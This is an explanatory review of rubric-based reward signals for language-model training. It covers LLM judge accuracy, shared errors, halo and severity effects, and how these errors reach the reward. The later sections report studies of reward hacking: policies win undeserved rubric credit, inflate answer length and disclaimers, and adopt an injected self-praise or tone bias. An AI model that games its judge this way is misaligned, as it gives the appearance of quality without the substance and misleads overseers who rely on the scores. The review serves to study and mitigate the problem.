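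POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the current rollouts differ, has a similarly mixed record. It averaged 53.0 in the MatrixReward tests, again below GRPO. But *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found POW3R 0.9 points better than GRPO on average. That paper's own method, which uses a statistical model from exam design to account for each criterion's difficulty, gained another 0.8 points. A reweighting rule that works with one set of rubrics and one judge can evidently fail with another, so developers have good reason to compare it with equal weights on their own data before relying on it.

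## How accurate and how separate the criterion scores are

Every rule for combining scores depends on the criterion scores that the judge returns. No choice of weights can correct the error if the judge scores an answer's accuracy wrongly. If the judge's general impression of an answer determines its scores for both accuracy and clarity, a developer who weights them separately is weighting the same thing twice. Researchers check the scores by comparing them with human verdicts on each criterion and by measuring how independently the scores for different criteria vary.

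### Agreement with physicians

In the best-known comparison, from HealthBench, physicians judged whether chatbot replies met particular criteria, and OpenAI used *macro F1* to compare their verdicts with those of its grader, GPT-4.1. An F1 score measures how well a judge detects one kind of case, counting both misses and false alarms, and macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that this averaging makes macro F1 less sensitive than plain agreement to how common each verdict is. If replies meet 80% of the criteria, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with the physicians 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is 0.44.

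*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, close to the physicians' agreement with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on HealthBench's 29,511 physician-labelled verdicts, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

That doesn't make the model a better judge than a physician, because the physicians often disagreed. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians independently check replies against the criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

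Disagreement among people can hide a judge's mistakes. Suppose half the criteria are clear, and two physicians agree on 95% of them, while the judge agrees with a physician on 88%. On the other half, physicians split 60 to 40, so two of them agree 52% of the time, but a judge that always takes the majority view agrees with a physician 60% of the time. Overall, the judge agrees with a physician 74% of the time and two physicians agree 73.5% of the time, although the judge is worse on the clear criteria. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same kind of problem in tests on code summaries and similar texts. When human raters disagreed, comparing judges with a pooled human label often made the judges appear to match or surpass people.

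### Error rates of current judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three judges from their vendors' faster, cheaper ranges on 5,003 text-criterion pairs. The table gives their accuracy in percent. The first two rows are yes-or-no verdicts. The others are mostly ratings on a scale, which count as correct only if they exactly match the rounded average human rating. The last column shows how often one human rater matched the rounded average of the others.

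| Texts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 | – |
| Medical replies (HealthBench) | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | – |
| English learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 51.4 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED-Turn) | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
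| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | – |
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.6 |

On yes-or-no criteria, the judges were wrong 20% to 30% of the time. Accuracy on the rating scales is harder to interpret because the scales have different numbers of levels and a near miss counts as an error. High accuracy can also be unimpressive, because simple rules can achieve it. On LFQA, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer would score 68.1%. On HelpSteer2, always giving the same rating would score 60.0%, better than all three judges.

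The essays show a common problem with ratings. Human raters gave 4s and 5s in 36% of their scores, while none of the three judges did so in more than 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions the criterion texts don't mention. Rao and Callison-Burch also rounded half-point scores up, which raised almost half of the essay labels and made the judges look somewhat stricter than they were.

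*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on one of four criteria. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. The table shows each model's agreement with the median rating of three experts, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement. The last column compares each expert with the other two and averages the results.

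| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The experts gave 86% of the summaries the top mark for fluency, but Gemma 3 matched the experts' mark only 13% of the time. The summaries were all in lower case, and the judges had to look for capitalization errors under this criterion, so they may have deducted points that the experts did not. Both judges still tended to rank the more fluent summaries higher, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30, against about 0.4 on the other criteria. Scores can therefore be badly wrong in absolute terms and still contain some of the information that training needs.

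Judges may score rollouts more accurately than writing by people. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models graded mathematics solutions with a step-by-step rubric. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of solutions written by models, but on only 37.7% of those by high-school students. A second human grader matched the expert on 82% of a sample of the students' solutions. The other three judges also did better on model-written solutions, though DeepSeek-V3.2's average squared error was nearly the same for both groups. Error rates from student essays may therefore overstate judges' errors during training.

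### Errors that judges share

Two obvious remedies for an unreliable judge are to ask several judges or to pay for a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at both by comparing the LLM judges with Jev, a model from TypeSafe that assigns probabilities to the permitted answers and writes no reasoning. Because Jev works so differently, one might expect it to make different mistakes.

The three LLM judges shared most of Jev's most confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong verdicts Jev was most confident about in each of the seven rating panels and checked how the judges had answered. Of these 252 answers, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake. Judges can also agree because they are all strict, so the researchers calculated how often each judge gave that wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human label. At those rates, independent errors would have matched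 only 50.3% of the time.

High reasoning effort didn't help, as 97.2% of answers still repeated the mistake. The vendors' more expensive models repeated it in 94.8% of answers. Accuracy doesn't seem to have improved much either. Jev's verdicts stayed fixed, and they were significantly worse than an LLM judge's in 4 of 27 comparisons with the standard judges, 2 with high effort, and 4 with the more expensive models. However, the study didn't test flagship models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the more expensive Google and DeepSeek models were older than the cheaper ones.

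Some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most human raters didn't share. Where several people had rated the text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on items the raters disagreed about. But Rao and Callison-Burch also found repeated mistakes on items where the raters were unanimous, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain all the shared errors.

A panel of judges cannot correct the errors they all share. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of criteria and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 10.4%. If every judge is instead wrong on the same 10% of criteria, and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 13%, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring this below 10%. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single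 judge.

Choosing judges from different developers helps somewhat. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after correcting for differences in how they used the scale. A panel of three related models therefore provides fewer than three independent opinions. But mixing families didn't reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable result.

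Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they are right. Across the seven rating panels, pairs of judges consistently agreed more with each other than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, for example, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. The check in *QUEST*, where two judges put most pairs of reports in the same order, has the same limitation. How much this limitation matters depends on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on questions about culture. On a rubric with checkable answers, judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other, but on two subjective rubrics the figures were only 58% and 66%.

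In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, or by 0.074 compared with having the same model edit other parts. But agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, the clarifications had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

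### Halo

In their survey, Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent units". A *halo* breaks that independence, because the rater's overall impression of an answer pulls its criterion scores together. For example, a judge that gives a story a high score for humour might also score its accuracy too highly.

High correlations between scores don't prove that this has happened. A careful writer tends to get the facts right and explain them clearly, so even a perfect judge's scores for accuracy and clarity would be correlated. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in HelpSteer2's human labels, where correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. To detect a halo, a researcher has to remove the correlation that comes from the answers themselves.

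Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, attempted this in an audit of 12 judges, with the hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school exam. Each essay received five scores from 0 to 200, for a total of up to 1,000, and every judge scored it three times. Sunkavalli then fitted a statistical model known as a many-facet Rasch model:

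$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

The left side compares the chance of grade k with the chance of the grade below. On the right, θ_n is the overall quality of essay n, α_j is the severity of judge j, δ_d is the difficulty of criterion d, ρ_r accounts for differences between repetitions, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching grade k. The model gives an expected score for every combination of essay, judge and criterion.

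A standardized *residual* is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the expected spread. If a judge gives one essay surprisingly high scores for both grammar and argument, both residuals are positive. Five criteria form ten pairs, and the judge's *residual halo* is the average correlation between residuals across these pairs. A value of 0 means that, on average, an unexpectedly high score on one criterion doesn't help predict whether the others will be unexpectedly high or low.

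With essay quality removed, the correlations averaged 0.264 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The three versions of Claude Sonnet were between 0.15 and 0.20, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest value. Without that adjustment, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.79, so real differences between essays probably accounted for much of the raw correlation.

The human baseline came from trained raters of English essays in the ASAP collection, whose residual halos were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on another. The average LLM judge therefore looked much worse than people on the first set and about the same on the second. The original test combined the sets into a baseline of 0.148 and required the judges to exceed it by more than 0.10. They exceeded that threshold by only 0.016.

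A later check reversed this result. The LLM judges scored the same English essays as the human raters, on the same criteria, and Sunkavalli analysed all their scores together.

| Essays | LLM judges | Median judge | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had a stronger halo than the more affected human rater. The human raters' halo values also rose sharply, although their scores hadn't changed, because the model now estimated essay quality from a different group of raters. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the first comparison but considers the question unresolved. The check provides no good evidence that judges have a stronger halo than trained people. The measure is also weak because a judge that correctly rates an essay higher than the other raters do would have correlated residuals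 too.

Scoring each criterion in its own call lowered the median residual halo of six cheap judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. In training, however, scoring criteria separately mattered much more for a small judge than for a larger one.

Haldar and colleagues also used a separate call for each criterion, and their judges kept the four criteria fairly distinct. They measured agreement between each pair of criteria as if the two lists of scores came from two raters. The average agreement across the six pairs was 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. It was 0.45 for crowd workers, which suggests that they gave much the same score on all four criteria.

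But the judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts. In the experts' scores, coherence correlated with relevance (0.52) and consistency with fluency (0.43). In Gemma 3's scores, the strongest correlation was between coherence and fluency (0.53), and consistency and fluency were negatively correlated (−0.42). So even when a judge's scores distinguish four qualities, those may not be the four that the rubric names.

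The summary study probably overstates how separate the scores are. Its measure counts a difference in level as disagreement, so two criteria that rank every summary identically could still get a low value if the judge scored one much more harshly. Both judges were far stricter on fluency than on consistency, which may explain part of Gemma 3's −0.42. The essay audit's residuals avoid this problem because the statistical model adjusts for each criterion's difficulty.

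An earlier study, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), reported much worse results. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same call. The rank correlations between most criteria exceeded 0.93. The criterion scores also often failed to explain the overall verdict, leaving 26% of its variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without extended reasoning.

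These results come from older judges and a format that encourages a halo effect, and the correlations don't adjust for answer quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analyzed GPT-4o on the same benchmark and found that correctness, completeness and style mostly reflected a single factor, but conciseness and safety did not. The unexplained verdicts matter more for implicit aggregation, where the judge's overall opinion is the reward, than when a program computes the reward from the criterion scores alone.

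### Strict judges, new versions and new wording

Two judges can rank answers about equally well and still give very different scores. On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 below it, a gap of 219 points out of 1,000. All 12 judges' correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in severity doesn't affect a correlation. On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% of the scale apart, compared with about 1% for the two trained human raters. Picking the extremes among 11 judges exaggerates this contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the human raters.

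A judge's severity can depend on the type of criterion. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a particular conversation and stricter on HealthBench's 34 general ones. Severity can also depend on the quality of the answer. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges became harsher relative to people as the essays improved, which narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad essays. One set showed no such pattern and another showed the reverse, so a developer can't assume that one correction will work for all tasks.

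Updating the judge can change how strictly it scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the ENEM scores by 133 points on average, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The other three version changes in the audit shifted scores by 19 to 71 points. These were hosted models, so changes in the serving software may have contributed. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually reveal four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest required about 100 essays.

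Subtracting a judge's average difference from human scores, measured on 100 essays, reduced its typical error from 191 to 160 points. This removed the judge's general severity but not its disagreements with the human scores on particular essays. Averaging repeated calls didn't remove them either. Most judges gave fairly reproducible scores after one call, and averaging more calls mainly made a biased score more stable.

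Changing the prompt can also move scores without making them more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten reasoning models to judge whether 600 answers were correct. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points and switching models changed it by up to 56.1, but accuracy rarely changed much. Stricter judges catch more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones, so overall accuracy can stay nearly the same. Rewording a rubric can affect some judges more than others. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from strict to lenient (Kendall's τ = 0.89), but paraphrasing the English one changed the order considerably (τ = 0.56).

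Wording does sometimes change accuracy. On HealthBench, Han and Kim found that the official grading prompt scored 0.062 lower on macro F1 than a prompt based on the physicians' original guideline. Hisada and colleagues compared a plain Japanese translation of HealthBench with their localized version. For the same replies, verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge simply graded again. One criterion concerned the ingredients of an Italian cough syrup. If the product's name had been replaced with a Japanese one, the criterion would have penalized a true statement, because the Japanese product has different ingredients. The two versions still ranked 18 models in much the same order (τ = 0.82).

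### How the errors reach the reward

A simple model shows which of these errors affect training. Suppose rollout i's score on criterion k consists of its true quality q_ik, the judge's severity b_k, a halo h_i that adds the same amount to every criterion, and a separate error e_ik. If the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum is

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k q_{ik} + \sum_k w_k b_k + h_i + \sum_k w_k e_{ik}$$

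and the margin over rollout j is

$$S_i - S_j = \sum_k w_k (q_{ik} - q_{jk}) + (h_i - h_j) + \sum_k w_k (e_{ik} - e_{jk})$$

Constant severity shifts the weighted sum but cancels in the margin until scores reach the end of the scale, as leniency did in the lighthouse example. A change of judge version is therefore harmless if one version scores the whole group. The difference in severity remains if a developer compares new scores with stored scores from an older version. On a 10-point scale, the Sonnet update would shift scores by about 1.3 points, more than the 1-point threshold for a clear win in Huang and colleagues' procedure.

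If a judge is harsher on better answers, its severity doesn't cancel out when two answers are compared. If it halves the differences in accuracy scores, it halves accuracy's contribution to the margin, as if the developer had halved that criterion's weight. Changes in wording can have the same effect, or can lead the judge to score a different quality from the intended one. A wrong verdict on a yes-or-no criterion with a weight of 0.2 moves the weighted sum by 2 points, more than twice the 0.8 that separated the two lighthouse stories.

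Averaging over the criteria partly cancels their separate errors, but the halo term does not shrink, however many criteria the rubric contains. Errors that several judges share likewise remain after averaging their scores.

A halo can also weaken the effect of the weights by pulling each score towards the answer's average. In the earlier example of the parent with a feverish child, the first reply scored 9 for safety and 5 for clarity, and the second scored 6 and 9. With safety counting double, the first led by 0.67 points. If a halo moves every score halfway to the reply's average, the scores become 8 and 6 for the first reply, and 6.75 and 8.25 for the second. The lead falls to 0.08. The weights are unchanged, but the result is much closer to what equal weights would give. A halo causes a further problem for methods such as Focal Reward, because it can raise the score on the one criterion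 where a good answer fails, making the room for improvement look smaller than it is.

Sunkavalli's data allow a rough estimate of how much error remains in a margin, the difference between two essays' scores. For a single score of an ENEM essay, differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance, the judges' general severity for 16.7%, their disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%, and variation between repeated calls for 7.8%. When one judge compares two essays on the same topic, the judge's severity and the small effects of the topic cancel. Differences between essays then make up about 72% of the remaining variance. That figure is optimistic, because it counts mistakes shared by all the judges as real differences in quality.

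Rollouts from one policy are usually more alike than student essays are. If their quality were only half as spread out and the judge's errors stayed the same size, the share of a margin's variance that comes from real differences would fall to about 39%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measured a similar effect in benchmarks, where differences between ten current frontier models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of questions.

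## What happens to the scores when a model is trained on them

Researchers usually test a judge on answers from models that have never trained against it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those the judge scores too highly by mistake, so these mistakes become more common even though the judge stays the same. A score that ranks ordinary answers well can therefore fail as a training target.

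Suppose a judge accepts a third-person lighthouse story as first-person whenever the keeper speaks a line of dialogue. Of the policy's stories, 1% contain such a line, and they are otherwise no better than the rest. The first-person rule has a weight of 0.2, so the mistake adds Δr = 0.2 to a reward that runs from 0 to 1. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of such a story by

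$$\exp(\Delta r / \beta)$$

With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 148, and the share of stories with the line rises from 1% to 60%. The mistake would barely affect a test of ranking before training, when only 2% of story pairs have the line in just one story, but that share rises to 48% after training. Actual figures will differ because GRPO rescales rewards and real training stops short of the ideal solution, but the policy moves in the same direction.

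*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without raising the quality that the developer wants. In the example, the judge credits the story with meeting the criterion about dialogue when it doesn't, a mistake that a better judge would avoid. A story could also meet all three criteria and still be worse, for instance by running to forty paragraphs when the rubric doesn't mention length. Fixing that problem would require a better rubric.

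### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and changed only the judge between runs. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers throughout training, but its grades did not affect the reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts in both domains.

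With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end of the run, at about step 475. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. The science score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and levelled off at about the same point. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. They calculated an exploitation rate,

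$$\frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The table shows this rate for each run, along with the growth in answer length and the change in overall quality when models compared the answers without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Subject and judge | New credits rejected by the panel | Growth in length | Change in overall quality |
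|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

As the exploitation rate rose, the gap between the training reward and the panel's score also widened, so undeserved credit was accumulating. The rise therefore can't be due only to real improvements running out while the judge's random mistakes continued. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 points.

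Results were similar on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B peaked at 0.319 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. At that step, the policy trained with the better judge therefore scored about 0.04 higher, a difference equal to more than a third of its total gain.

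Across all four runs, the judge wrongly credited criteria 53,447 times. In 36% of these cases, it accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement with several parts. In 35%, it inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted something related but less specific. The grading prompt told the judge to reject an answer if any part of a criterion was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent some of these mistakes, though the study didn't try this.

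Some of the rejected credits in the remaining 15% to 28% with GPT-OSS-120B could be ordinary disagreement rather than exploitation. On a separate set of answers graded by experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 of about 80 and the panel members scored between 79 and 81, so by that measure the panel is no better than the judge it was checking.

Grading every checkpoint with a panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs only the policy. They sample ten answers to each question from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In the GPT-4o-mini runs, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use this check to decide when to stop training.

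This test also showed that training had brought out little of the policy's existing ability. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained policy scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without the rubric in the prompt. The policy could apparently write most of what the rubric required, but mainly didn't know what to include.

### Answers that meet the rubric and are still worse

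Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the last column of the table is negative. For the medical policy, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

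The rubrics rewarded this way of writing. Criteria that asked for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about errors or unwanted content that they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the panel's rating for safety fell a little.

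The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral, though. Its prompt had the judges score conciseness separately, count false claims, and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. Those are reasonable preferences for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model. On HealthBench prompts, the drop in overall quality was only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and didn't train with a more balanced rubric, so they can't say how much of the loss one would prevent.

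### Training against a known bias

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a bias of their own in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers from the policy, Qwen3-4B, against a rubric. Another copy checked each answer for a chosen feature, which added 0.5 to the reward if present. The score without this bonus is the "clean" score. It comes from the same model as the biased score, so the study has no stronger grader.

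The features were a preference for certain words, a particular tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed a threshold. The last column gives the trained policy's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, or on HealthBench.

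| Training task | Added bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
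| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Hacking appeared in six of eight settings. The exceptions were the tone when training on instructions and the layout when training on health questions. The policy never learned either one, probably because it rarely produced them there and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in some of the rollouts.

The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers had the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Hacking generally started earlier when the ratio was higher, which makes sense because the policy was picking up the feature as it learned the task. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so it took over 450 steps to spread, but it did the most damage. In three of the six cases, a run of 300 steps, the length Gunjal and colleagues used, would have ended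 before hacking began.

Once hacking began, it usually spread fast, except with the layout, which the policy had trouble producing. When asked directly for the layout, Qwen3-4B produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Scores in the rows without a bias are higher by 6.0 to 9.6 points on IFBench and 3.0 to 11.3 on HealthBench, which is how much a perfect correction of that one fault would gain. Wang, Hao and colleagues didn't test a more capable judge or a revised rubric. They also found that the damage may not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bias scored 8.5.

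Training logs can reveal the problem without a clean score. An LLM agent compared early and late answers, looked for a spreading habit, and then narrowed down when it started. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 training steps. Simpler monitors that followed a fixed procedure step by step missed three of the six cases.

### Longer answers

Longer answers are the easiest symptom to see. In Huang and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, average length rose from 463 before training to 1,351 with fixed weights and 1,083 with the adaptive weights of Focal Reward. The increase was larger on science prompts, where Qwen3-30B went from 1,020 to 6,120 with fixed weights and 5,000 with adaptive ones.

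Longer answers alone don't prove hacking, because the original answers may have been too short. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, answers became 2.8 times as long while the panel's rubric score and the HealthBench score both improved. In the general runs with Qwen2.5-7B, average scores on hard criteria rose from 3.24 to 5.24 with fixed weights and to 5.71 with adaptive weights, which produced the shorter answers. Hacking can also produce short answers, as the wrong answers to mathematics problems showed.

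Longer answers give a policy more chances to be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through training and found that meeting more presence criteria was correlated with making more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01). A patient reading the longer answer would therefore see more false statements, though each statement was about as reliable as before.

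Correcting for length is a more informative test of an improvement. When Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with human-written rubrics, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 30.0% to 46.4%. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, the rate barely changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%. The adjustment may also remove credit for useful detail, but a gain that depends entirely on longer answers is suspect.

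### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies what is rewarded by ignoring a random selection of criteria each time. It ignores the same criteria for every rollout in a group, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

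To see the effect, let δ_k be how far a rollout's verdict on criterion k lies above the group's average. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, the rollout's lead before GRPO divides by the spread has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one rollout leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A rollout whose lead comes from one criterion gets a noisier reward, which should slow learning from it. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown the mechanism.

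They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and also graded it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs 20 times as much. Without dropout, the stronger grader's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions, the stronger grader's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. These results support Mahmoud and colleagues' findings, although both teams work mainly at Scale AI and used the same weak judge.

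Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. Peak scores barely changed on HealthBench-Hard and rose by about two points on ResearchQA. The main benefit is a slower decline after the peak, though the ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points with dropout. Stopping the ordinary ResearchQA run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5%, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody is checking the policy with a stronger grader and the right time to stop is unknown.

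The fraction of criteria dropped also matters. On the medical task, dropping 60% of them gave a score late in training half a point lower than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little. Near-duplicate criteria cause another problem. If three criteria state the same requirement and the program drops each with probability one half, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them as a unit, which raised the scores given by the stronger grader in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Neither version of dropout can penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

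### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

As training continues, more criteria become saturated. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion as saturated only when every rollout in the group gets full marks on it, so that it no longer affects the advantages. RARE uses GPT-5.4 to compare the rollouts and write up to three replacements based on differences that the rest of the rubric doesn't capture. The judge then scores the same rollouts on the new criteria, and all other criteria and scores don't change.

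In one example, all eight scripts included the elements a user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues, and the scripts' scores now ranged from zero to full marks.

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts and tested it on twelve fixed measures of quality. Its average score was 63.7 before training, 72.0 after training with a fixed rubric for each prompt, and 75.8 after training with RARE. The 3.82-point gain over the fixed rubric came from replacement criteria that targeted flaws. Replacements that described desirable qualities added only 1.98 points. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, human raters preferred the script from the flaw-targeting version in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed rubric in 13. Gains on other writing tasks were smaller; on WritingBench, the score rose from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10.

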